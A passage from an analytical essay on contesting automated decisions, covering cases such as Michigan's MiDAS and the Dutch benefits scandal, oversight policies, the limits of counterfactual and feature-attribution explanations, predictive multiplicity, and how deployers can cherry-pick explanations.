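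By then the National Ombudsman had criticised the tax office in a 2017 report for its treatment of more than 200 families. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, a persistent lawyer and two members of parliament had exposed the wider practice. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021.

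The state offered €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, even if their losses were smaller. By 2025, it had recognised more than 40,000 such parents. It also cancelled debts and set up payments for their children. Parents with larger losses have to apply separately, and many have waited years for an answer.

These parents' cases show a limit of contestation that the Michigan example does not. An appeal helps when an official has decided a case wrongly under the rules. But if the court accepts a harsh rule, the parent loses even after a fair hearing.

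### Justification before use

Governments often respond to such failures by requiring an official to oversee each automated decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies from around the world and found two problems. Most of the evidence suggests that people are bad at this task, which a later section discusses. The policies also give agencies an excuse to adopt faulty systems, because the agencies can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

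Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who chose to use such a system more responsible than the detective.

Green would instead make an agency justify a high-stakes system before using it. The agency would first write a report showing that the system crosses no "red line", meaning a use too harmful for any gain in accuracy to make it acceptable. It would then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which depends on how rigorously it has been tested, how open its code and data are, and how high the stakes are. Green combines the two as follows.

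| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people; algorithm may assist if research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; algorithm may assist if research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it has to test them together, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. It also needs a plan for monitoring the results. It would then publish the report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule that requires city departments to get the City Council's permission before using surveillance technology.

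Michigan's software would almost certainly have failed this process. Deciding whether someone meant to deceive the agency takes judgement, and the program had no way to assess intent. Checking just ten random findings would have been enough to expose the problem. If 85% of findings were wrong, the chance that all ten would be right is 0.15¹⁰, or about six in a billion.

Gillis and Simons (2019) reach a similar view of private companies in *Explanation < Justification*. They define accountability as having to justify one's choices to someone with real powers of oversight and enforcement. An isolated person with little information rarely has such powers, so Gillis and Simons would require companies to give most justifications to well-resourced regulators, while still designing the system. An explanation of how a model works is useful only if it helps to justify the model's rules. Michigan's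 agency, for instance, could have explained that it treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, but it would have struggled to justify doing so.

### What prevention can miss

Advance checks can fail too, especially if they test for the wrong thing. Michigan paid a consulting firm to oversee the development of MiDAS, and an agency manager said the firm helped ensure that the system did what the agency had requested. The agency's director later testified that "it did what we thought it was to do". The fault was in the specification, so an audit that only compared the software with its specification would have passed it.

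Outside watchdogs can also fail. Australia had an ombudsman and an information commissioner throughout Robodebt, and the Royal Commission criticised both, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Approval by elected politicians does not guarantee protection either. Dutch politicians had wanted a tough approach to benefit fraud, so they might well have approved the rules that ruined these families. Legislatures also disagree about how much to require of deployers in advance, and Colorado has already changed its approach.

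Rare errors are particularly hard to find by testing. Suppose a system makes a million decisions and one in 1,000 is wrong because the software mishandles an unusual type of contract. A random sample of 100 decisions has about a 90% chance of containing no such error (0.999¹⁰⁰), but the errors would still affect 1,000 people. If 7% of them appealed, roughly the proportion of Michigan's fraud cases that appeals resolved, there would be 70 appeals about the same type of contract, and anyone who read them together could find the fault.

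Complaints therefore help find defects as well as correct decisions. The Idaho lawsuit exposed the unusable records behind the budget formula, and Australian tribunal members identified the flaw in income averaging years before the government abandoned it. But there was no duty to act on what the appeals revealed. If Michigan had required its agency to suspend any rule that judges rejected in most appeals, the agency would have had to stop the automatic findings, given the 8% figure. Such a duty would meet much of Mashaw's objection, although random checks would still be needed to find errors that nobody appeals.

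Prevention does not help people it has failed to protect, which is the strongest reason to keep individual rights. Switching off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 spared future claimants, but it did not return Bauserman's tax refund or cancel Cahoo's penalty. They needed someone to reverse the findings against them and repay what the agency had taken. The Michigan Supreme Court reasoned similarly that a constitutional right without a remedy is only an obligation the state can fulfil or ignore as it likes.

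## Does a challenge need an explanation?

To ask for a finding of fraud to be reversed, Patti Jo Cahoo and Grant Bauserman each had to say what was wrong with it. Many scholars conclude that a right to contest implies a right to explanation, because people can hardly object to a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Huang and Grote find this argument in the legal scholars Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) and Brkan (2019), and Vredenburgh makes a similar link in arguing for self-advocacy.

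In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, tied the right to contest an automated decision to a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a bad risk. The firm that made the assessment then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The Court held that people have a right to information about the logic of an automated decision mainly so that they can contest it, and that this right amounts to "a genuine right to an explanation". It reasoned that people who did not understand the reasons for a decision would not get the full benefit of their right to contest it.

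The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula is not enough. It may be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. But the Court added that anyone who wants to check whether their data are correct must rely on their separate right of access to the data. The applicant in the invented loan scheme, whose file contains another person's missed payments, would need that right.

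In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) accept that people need a good explanation to judge whether a decision is worth contesting. They doubt that an explanation can settle the dispute, because it describes how the system reached a decision, not whether it followed the rules. They give the example of Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. Germany's competition authority cleared the airline because it could show from sales and price records, without an account of the algorithm, that the cheaper seats had sold out first and that prices within each class were in line with earlier years. Aler Tubella and colleagues therefore want deployers to record the inputs to each decision and keep the version of the model that made it, since a model that has learned from new data may give a different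 answer.

### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues set out to determine what evidence should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. They distinguish three decisions that can differ for the same applicant:

- normatively correct: approve if y = 1
- epistemically correct: approve if p(x) > τ
- actual: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay, and x is the applicant's true features. The true probability that someone with those features repays is p(x), and τ is the probability the lender requires. The lender doesn't know y or p(x). It has only a model's estimate, p̂, and the features on file, x̃, which may contain mistakes.

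Suppose a lender requires a repayment probability above 80%, and 75% of people with a certain applicant's features repay. Refusing the applicant is epistemically correct, meaning that the features justify it. If this applicant would have repaid, the refusal is still normatively incorrect, though nobody can know that at the time. If 85% of such people actually repay but the model estimates 75%, refusing this applicant is also epistemically incorrect.

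"Correct" here means only that the decision fits the lender's own aims. An applicant could object that an 80% threshold is too strict, or that the lender should not use certain features at all, but Freiesleben and colleagues leave these ethical objections aside. Their approach is practical because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender will find it hard to dismiss an argument based on its own principles. It is less useful against a deployer that does not want to find its mistakes.

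From these definitions they derive four levels of contestability. The table lists them from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges what this person would do | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | This person's true features do not justify the decision | Wrong inputs, predictive multiplicity |
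| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some similar profile | Counterfactuals or Anchors, with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar profile | LIME, with a correct intuition |

### Why common explanations fall short

An explanation can look like proof of a mistake when it clashes with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit records and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get. Something is wrong with the model, but not necessarily with the refusal, because the model may have been right to refuse the smaller loan and wrong to approve the larger one. (They had let this model grow unusually complex. It was right about 68% of applicants, while a lender that approved everyone would have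 been right about 70%.)

They also construct an artificial case in which the truth is known. An applicant's only feature, x, equals their true probability of repaying, and the lender should approve everyone whose x is at least 0.5. The model instead estimates that probability as 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest.

For an applicant with x = 0.20, the model's estimate is 0.40, so the lender correctly refuses. A counterfactual explanation could truthfully add that the lender would have approved them at x = 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. The applicant might reply that two such similar people should get the same decision. They should, but the correct decision for both is refusal, so the counterfactual has exposed a mistaken approval at x = 0.26.

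LIME, which estimates how each feature affects the result for similar profiles, can establish even less. For someone with x = 0.60, it would accurately show that a higher x lowers the model's estimate. Anyone who knows that a higher x means a better chance of repayment would recognize this as a real fault in the model. Yet the model correctly approves this person and makes the right decision for everyone whose x is within 0.1 of theirs.

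Anchors looks for a few features that almost always determine the model's decision about similar people. Suppose it shows that the model refuses applicants who have a low bank balance and want a long loan, and a refused applicant knows that large savings should be enough for approval. The model must then be wrong about people with a low balance and large savings who want a long loan. If the applicant has large savings, the refusal is wrong, but the applicant can show this from the savings alone, without Anchors. If the applicant doesn't have them, the error is in decisions about other people.

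This argument relies on the intuition that similar cases should get the same decision, which is often wrong. A lender may have good reason to treat two almost identical applicants differently if one is 17 and the other is 18 and legally able to borrow. Most models make some errors, so finding one in a similar case is a weak reason to reverse a decision, though it may be a good reason to look at the case again.

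### Wrong inputs and overruling evidence

The simplest evidence against a decision is proof that the deployer used wrong data. If an applicant proves their true features and the model gives a different decision for them, the original decision was epistemically incorrect, provided the model is right. A lender can hardly deny that a model it relies on is right. In the loan scheme, if the city accepts that the applicant missed only one payment, it cannot still refuse the loan without rejecting its own formula.

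Overruling evidence concerns something the model never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, the student could produce earlier drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. The flag may have been reasonable given only the finished text, but the drafts justify a different conclusion. A loan applicant who could disprove only two of the three missed payments, and so had 18 points, might offer proof of ten years' rent paid on time. The formula doesn't include rent payments, so someone at the city would have to decide how much weight to give them.

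Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decisions should rest on all the available evidence, and prove that using more evidence does not increase the number of wrong decisions on average. The result holds for the best possible models if wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting an applicant count equally, and if the lender has the extra information about everyone. But in an appeal, applicants send only information that helps them, and lenders rarely have a model that can weigh it, so the applicant has to persuade a person. Lenders have most reason to listen when the model is often wrong or the case is borderline.

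### When equally good models disagree

The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give the same person different decisions. Developers make many choices that have no single right answer, such as which random numbers to start training with. Other choices would have produced a model that was just as good overall but made its mistakes about different people.

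Suppose developers train 100 equally good models, of which 30 would approve a certain applicant and 70 would refuse. The applicant's features justify one decision or the other:

- If they justify approval, the 70 models that refuse are wrong.
- If they justify refusal, the 30 models that approve are wrong.

Either way, at least 30 of the 100 models are wrong about this person, so a model drawn at random errs with a probability of at least 0.30. In general:

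probability of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

The bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows its decision, so it does not show that the applicant's refusal is wrong, or even that it has a 30% chance of being wrong. Once the lender has used one of the 70 models that refuse, that refusal is right or wrong together with the other 69. If it is right, the error rate of a random draw is exactly 0.30. To estimate the chance that it is wrong, we would need some independent idea of how likely the features are to justify approval.

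The bound also assumes that the data on file are correct. In the loan scheme, every model would use the same incorrect record of four missed payments, and all 100 might refuse the loan. The bound would then be zero even though the decision was wrong.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity the conflict ratio and explains how to estimate it. Developers retrain the model many times with different settings and on different random samples of the data, then keep the versions that are accurate enough. The sampling made a difference in one test, where the researchers created data in which half the cases were impossible to tell apart, so models should have split evenly on them. Training 10,000 models on identical data missed much of the conflict because the models mostly behaved alike,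 while training only 200 models on random samples came close to measuring its true level.

The number also depends on what counts as "equally good". In their test on US employment data, the best model was right about 78% of the time, and the researchers kept every model within ten percentage points of it. A lender could reasonably object that a model with 68% accuracy is not as good as its own. The models might disagree less under a stricter limit. Freiesleben and colleagues prefer to define the set as the models that the same development process could have produced.

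*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that, on data about prison inmates, many similarly accurate models agreed about individuals far more often than the theoretical minimum. Where the models disagreed, the simple policy of giving each inmate the lowest risk that any model assigned worked well. A lender that gave applicants the same benefit of the doubt would have to approve everyone whom any of its models would approve, and would probably see more defaults.

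Freiesleben and colleagues include multiplicity among the grounds that can justify a reversal. It seems weaker than the others because it doesn't establish what the right decision is, whereas a proven error in the person's file does. A conflict ratio of 0.30 shows only that the model was a poor guide to the person's case, which is a strong argument for having a human decide it or for a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt.

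### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which obliges someone to review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is sufficient to change the decision. They adopt the triggering standard for contestability. The German credit applicant who could have had a loan of 1,382 but not 1,344 would probably meet the triggering standard but not the overturn standard.

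The lower standard suits people who have little information. A rejected applicant cannot be expected to prove that a model failed when the employer holds the model, the data and the expertise. However, a deployer that must review every case in which a model behaves oddly may end up reviewing most of its cases.

Huang and Grote then ask how well counterfactual explanations would reveal different kinds of failure. They consider these explanations most useful against discrimination, and say that an explanation need not describe the smallest change that would have altered the decision. In one of their examples, a job candidate, Kenji, would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. He should be able to rely on the statement about race even if a computer ranks the extra year as the smaller change.

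The counterfactual is often only part of the case. Kyle Behm would have needed to know that a better personality test result would have got him an interview. He would also have needed to show that his score reflected his bipolar disorder and that the disorder did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs that supported this, but another applicant could receive the same explanation and have no such reports.

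A negative result does not rule out discrimination either. A model may use postcodes as a stand-in for race, so changing the recorded race would make no difference. The decision may also change only when several features change together. An applicant who is neither white nor male might still be rejected if either feature changed alone, but interviewed if both did. To rule this out, someone would have to test every combination of changes, which takes seven tests for three yes-or-no features and 1,023 for ten.

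A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated him a low risk if he were not vegan. The pattern makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and iron deficiency causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron.

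Yaojun's diagnosis is overruling evidence, and the explanation helped him see that it mattered. Seeing this also took medical knowledge that most patients lack. He has shown that one reason for the prediction does not apply to him, which calls for a review, but the prediction could still be right, since thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness.

Explanations help least when the error is in the data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her that a ratio below a certain figure would have been enough, she could work out that hers was already lower and discover the error. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her something about her savings, which would not reveal it. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

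### Why advice and grounds for a challenge rarely coincide

Recourse tools should advise people to change only what they can, such as their debts. Features that a deployer has no right to use, such as race or age, are often unchangeable, so leaving unchangeable features out of the recommendations also removes much of the evidence of discrimination.

Advice can also fail to reveal errors in a record, as it did with the false payments in the loan scheme, though it sometimes exposes them. Suppose the city had recorded debts of $4,000 for someone who owed $2,000. If the advice were "with $2,000 less debt, you would have got the loan", the applicant would recognise their actual situation and could spot the error. This depends on the advice mentioning the feature that was recorded wrongly, so applicants cannot rely on it.

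Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual will serve both purposes. A deployer also has an interest in choosing one that reveals no mistake, which is one reason Huang and Grote argue for letting people choose for themselves.

### Letting people ask their own questions

Both 2026 papers propose letting people change some of the model's inputs and see what the result would have been, instead of receiving a counterfactual that the deployer has selected. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people test a limited set of relevant inputs, and Huang and Grote would allow a limited number of what-if questions.

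*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes such a procedure in more detail. A person could request access within 30 days of a decision and run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that made it. In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60 for an interview. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. She would then have grounds to appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. She would not automatically get the interview, because the employer might have a legitimate reason.

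The limit on questions makes it harder to reconstruct the model or infer other people's sensitive information from its answers. With enough answers, applicants could also learn how to game the model, and Huang and Grote worry that privileged people would be best placed to do so. But a low limit makes it easier to miss the crucial question. With fifty questions, an applicant could test all seven combinations of three features, but not all 1,023 combinations of ten.

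People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with headaches who knows everything about their life but not which details are relevant to a doctor. Behm knew about his disorder but might never have connected it with the personality test. Like Vredenburgh, Huang and Grote would therefore give people expert help. This would make challenges more effective but more expensive, which weakens the argument that counterfactuals are a cheap way to protect people.

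Even a few questions could help the loan applicant. If they entered an income of $2,000, debts of $4,000 and the one missed payment they know about, they would get 21 points and an approval. They would then know that the city had used different information or made a mistake in the calculation.

A copy of the record, listing each missed payment with its date and lender, would help the applicant find the error faster. The what-if questions would help most if the city refused to release the record or if the applicant wanted to know which errors were worth proving.

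### What the court cases suggest

Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. In the 120 that had ended, people who had obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 disputes, while those without any succeeded in one of 11. The quality of the explanation seemed to make little difference. Among people with evidence, 34 of the 36 who had received a detailed explanation succeeded, as did 33 of the 35 who had received none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

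These figures cannot show that access to evidence wins cases. As Stewart stresses, lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and a strong case may persuade a judge to order disclosure. Stewart classified all the cases alone. He counted people as having partial evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim, which someone with a strong case can probably do anyway. Government agencies and well-funded organisations brought 85 of the 120 cases, so the results are weak evidence of how a person appealing alone would fare. The comparison does show that people can win without an explanation from the deployer if they have another way to find out what the system did.

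### The information that each challenge needs

A challenge does not always need an explanation. What it needs depends on the objection, as the loan scheme illustrates.

| Objection | What can show it | Is an explanation needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The city used wrong data | The recorded inputs, then a new run with correct ones | No |
| The city ignored something important | The applicant's own evidence | No, but it helps the applicant choose what to send |
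| The model is a poor guide to this case | The share of equally good models that would approve | No |
| The refusal depended on race | A test that changes the recorded race, or other evidence of its effect | Yes |
| The formula is unfair | The formula and the city's reasons for it | Yes, along with a justification |

A discrimination challenge requires an explanation because the applicant is objecting to the reason for the decision. Every entry in their file might be accurate, and the model might predict repayment well, but they would still have a complaint if the city had counted their race against them. To make that complaint, they need to know, or be able to find out, what the decision depended on. The negative results of Freiesleben and colleagues therefore do not make counterfactuals useless for contestation. Their theorems concern whether a decision is accurate, and an accurate decision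 can still be discriminatory.

Answering an objection to the formula also requires a justification. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), drawing on earlier work, describes a justification as reasons that make a decision acceptable. The city would have to defend its choice of four points for each $1,000 of debt.

People seldom know what their objection is until they see some of this information. An applicant who receives only the recorded inputs may find them accurate and never suspect discrimination, while one who receives only the main reason may never discover that some inputs are false. The sensible default is to send both with the refusal, invite further evidence, and allow what-if questions when the stakes are high. The recorded inputs should come first, because they are easy to provide and often only the applicant can tell that they are wrong.

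The reviewer needs at least as much information as the person challenging the decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes guaranteeing reviewers access to the record, and to information about the model when they cannot understand the decision without it. A city reviewer who saw only the score of 12 could confirm that it was below 20, but could not discover that three of the missed payments belonged to someone else.

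## How explanations can be used to avoid giving a remedy

People who want to challenge a decision get most of their information from the deployer, which may lose money or face a legal claim if the challenge succeeds. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this conflict of interest makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for the purposes of transparency laws.

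### Why one decision has many true explanations

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, where the two sides want different things. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer works closely with the doctors who use it, and both gain if an explanation exposes a weakness. But when a bank refuses an applicant who suspects discrimination, the applicant wants an explanation that would reveal it, while the bank would rather give one that leaves nothing to dispute. Repeated dealings can keep people honest, because anyone caught giving bad explanations loses trust, but a refused applicant may get one explanation from a bank and never deal with it again.

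This conflict would matter less if each decision had a single correct explanation, because an outsider could compare the bank's version with it. Bordt and colleagues argue that complicated models have no such explanation. LIME measures how the model's output changes close to the applicant's data. SHAP, another widely used method, compares the applicant with a reference group and divides the difference in their scores among the features. Counterfactual methods look for changes that would reverse the decision. All of these methods are reasonable, but they give different answers. When Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same prediction, the results differed on which of 12 features mattered most. On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

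Even within one method, the deployer has choices to make. Suppose the city in the invented loan scheme uses SHAP to explain why its applicant scored only 12 points. For a simple formula, SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference group's average. The applicant's file shows an income of $2,000, four missed payments and debts of $4,000. The table compares these figures with those of two groups of approved people, both with an average income of $2,000.

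| Reference group | Average missed payments | Average debts | Average score | Effect of missed payments | Effect of debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone approved | 1 | $3,500 | 23 | −9 | −2 |
| Approved people with poor payment records | 4 | $1,250 | 23 | 0 | −11 |

Both calculations are correct. With the first group, missed payments account for most of the 11-point gap. With the second, debts account for all of it, so the applicant has no reason to check the missed payments, three of which belong to someone else. The city could defend the second comparison as fairer because the people in that group have records similar to the applicant's.

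Explanations also depend on which model the deployer chose. Bordt and colleagues trained two types of model on a diabetes dataset, and the models' predictions matched in 94% of cases. Yet SHAP produced different explanations for the two models, even in a case where they made the same prediction. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. A developer who picks one of two equally good models therefore affects which explanations will be available later, perhaps without realising it.

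### Choosing the harmless explanation

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation cherry-picked if the deployer's own ranking rule would have ranked a different one first. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The bank's software finds five profiles that the model would have approved.

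| Profile | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the bank prefers the explanation that changes the fewest features, it has to use profile 1. It would tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been a man and earned €3,000 more. This explanation does not prove that her gender determined the decision, but she could reasonably ask whether the bank would have refused a woman who earned €28,000.

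A bank that wanted to avoid this question could rank the profiles by distance instead. It would rescale income and age so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the applicant and the five profiles, and count a change of gender or job type as 1. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

profile 1: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044
profile 3: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

Profile 3 now comes first by a narrow margin, and it does not mention gender. The bank can truthfully say that it gave the applicant the closest counterfactual. The distance measure is a standard one, so an auditor would have no reason to object to it, but the bank chose it after seeing which explanation it would produce.

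### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues then simulated a deployer that gives an auditor its full code. The deployer ran DiCE, a popular tool for generating counterfactuals, on census data ten times for each person, with different random starting points. It secretly avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status.

When the deployer claimed to rank explanations by distance, the auditor could catch the deployer after checking ten people, because some explanations were not the closest available. When the deployer claimed to rank them by the number of features changed, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. Many explanations change the same number of features, so the deployer could usually find a harmless one that tied for the fewest changes.

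If 8% of cases show a discrepancy, a random sample of ten has about a 43% chance of containing none (0.92¹⁰). A larger audit would probably catch this deployer, but not one that looked at the results first and then announced a rule that fitted them.

Avoiding certain features does not always make explanations worse on average, so an auditor cannot rely on a drop in quality to detect it. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each covering the same 500 people. One run in each pair could change any feature, and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so it looked better than the unrestricted one. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first change that works, and a narrower search can sometimes find a simple one sooner. The random starting points often affected the results more than the restriction did. An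 auditor who saw only the finished explanations, without the code, would have even less evidence.

Researchers call it "fairwashing" when someone uses explanations to make an unfair model look fair. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model is fair.

### Shifting responsibility to the applicant

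A true explanation can also mislead people about who is at fault. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a fire that spreads quickly through an apartment building because the developer used flammable materials that broke the safety rules. The tenants ask for an explanation. The landlord could truthfully reply that the fire would not have spread if the tenants had installed fountain walls instead of keeping furniture and books along the walls.

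This is a good answer by the standards of algorithmic recourse because it describes something the tenants could do in their next apartment. The statement about the building materials doesn't suggest anything they could do, but it identifies who was responsible and could support a claim for damages.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that the example is silly, but they use it to show that recourse advice assumes the system itself is sound. A bank that answers a refusal with advice about debt implies that the applicant's finances are the problem. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that the applicant can be responsible. But suppose a bank tells a teacher that it would have approved an engineer. The bank is presenting the refusal as a result of the teacher's career, when it chose to judge people by their type of job.

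Even an explanation that gives the main reason can shift responsibility if it covers only the individual. A tool that predicts whether people will be arrested again learns partly from where the police have made arrests. If a court explains a high score by listing facts about the defendant, it leaves out the policing that helped produce those facts.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call the search for a convenient explanation "explanation hacking". They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers keep changing their analysis until they get a statistically significant result. A complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so a company looking for one that suits it is likely to find one. It could also give its customers and its regulator different explanations that are all true. Their understanding-first view requires an explanation to give the main reason for a decision.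 This would narrow the search, but they accept that it would not end explanation hacking.

Explanation hacking can happen without bad intentions. Researchers often recommend tailoring explanations to what each audience wants. This tailoring may start as an attempt to be helpful, but it also makes it easy to leave out awkward information.

### Empty reasons

A deployer may not need a good explanation to satisfy people. "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria" sounds like a reason but doesn't explain the refusal. Researchers call this a placebic explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several experiments on the effect. In one, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when given an empty explanation than when given none. In another, empty explanations from a system that recommended healthy choices changed people's trust as much as real ones did.

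Other experiments found an effect only when people thought a human had written the explanation. Empty reasons, for example, made human content moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. This suggests that people are harder to placate when they know they are dealing with a machine. An agency could get around this by sending the computer's decision in a letter signed by an employee. But people have more at stake in a benefit claim than in a health tip, so they may read the reasons more critically.

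Empty explanations are much less effective when people have to use them. *Beyond Satisfaction* also reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people working on chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after getting explanations they could act on than after getting empty ones. A regulator that wants to know whether a bank's letters are any good should therefore test them rather than ask customers whether they were satisfied. For example, it could put a mistake in a test file and see whether people who read the letter can find it.

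An explanation can contain too much information to be useful. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of a lender that sends a refused applicant a list of the 100 most important features, when another $200 of income would have been enough for approval. They warn that poor explanations can create an "illusion of accountability", because the lender appears to have answered for its decision although nobody has examined the real reasons.

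### Treating the explanation as the end of the matter

A deployer can also send an accurate, specific explanation and then decide it has done its duty. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that explanations may not give people a real voice without a way to contest the decision. Bordt and colleagues worry that explaining could become a box-ticking exercise, which is close to what Edwards and Veale meant by a "transparency fallacy".

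The welfare procedure that the Supreme Court rejected in *Goldberg v. Kelly* gave recipients good reasons but no chance to answer them in person.

Credit bureaus are a more recent example. When they do not grant relief, they generally close the complaint with an explanation. This is appropriate when the complaint is unfounded, but an explanation alone does not show that anyone checked the disputed entry. Someone whose file contains another person's debt needs the bureau to investigate and remove it, even if the bureau clearly explains why it is there.

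### Do explanations make people less likely to object?

John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, tested this on 800 people from a consumer panel. They imagined that a bank's AI had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. The applicant's details came from a real woman in the German credit data whom the model refused but would have accepted if she had been a man.

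John-Mathews divided the participants into eight groups of 100. Half of the groups read about a model that used gender, and half about one that did not. Within each half, one group received no explanation, and the others received one of the following:

- a table showing how many points the bank gave for each feature
- a chart of Shapley values, the kind of feature attribution that SHAP produces
- two counterfactuals, one about the size of the loan and one about its length

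The table shows how people reacted to the sexist refusal.

| Explanation | Made a critical comment | Wanted to contest the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 58% |
| Points table | 51% | 55% |
| Feature attribution | 55% | 66% |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 37% |

Counterfactuals significantly reduced critical comments compared with no explanation (p = 0.016). They also seemed to make people less willing to contest the refusal, but that result was not significant (p = 0.1). No other comparison with the unexplained refusal was significant, including how fair people found the decision and how much they trusted it. The experiment therefore does not show that explanations in general discourage people from objecting.

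The counterfactuals never mentioned gender, because John-Mathews included only features that an applicant could change. People the bank had refused because of their gender read the same sentences as people whose gender the model had ignored. They should have been suspicious of the sentence stating that the bank would have approved a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, more than twice what they had asked for.

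The experiment has several weaknesses. Participants only imagined the refusal, and wanting to contest a decision is not the same as doing it. Everyone in the sexist scenarios, even those who received no explanation, saw gender listed among the model's inputs. The points table in the appendix also contains a mistake. It gives the applicant's score as 201, when she needed more than 210, but the points for her details add up to 243. If participants saw that version, the points-table results are hard to interpret.

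Fewer objections can also be a good sign. People interviewed for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said they would need an explanation to appeal, but that it might also show them they had no reason to. The important test is whether an explanation helps people tell a wrongful refusal from an acceptable one. In the experiment, 66% of those who saw the feature attribution wanted to contest the sexist refusal, compared with 43% for the other refusal. With counterfactuals, the figures were 37% and 20%. John-Mathews concludes that only feature attributions significantly helped people tell the two apart. The points table may have helped too, since it drew critical comments from 51% of people in the sexist scenario and 35% in the other.

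Even the more revealing explanations did not help everyone equally. Among people who saw the points table or the attributions, 78% of those with higher education wanted to contest the sexist refusal and 47% the other refusal, compared with 36% and 32% of those without higher education. Less educated participants hardly distinguished between the two refusals, so better explanations alone might mainly help people who are already good at defending themselves.

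John-Mathews also points out that a company could hide discrimination without meaning to. Companies often test explanations on users and keep the version they like best. A bank that chose the version with the fewest negative reactions would choose counterfactuals, even if nobody there knew that these explanations concealed the role of gender.

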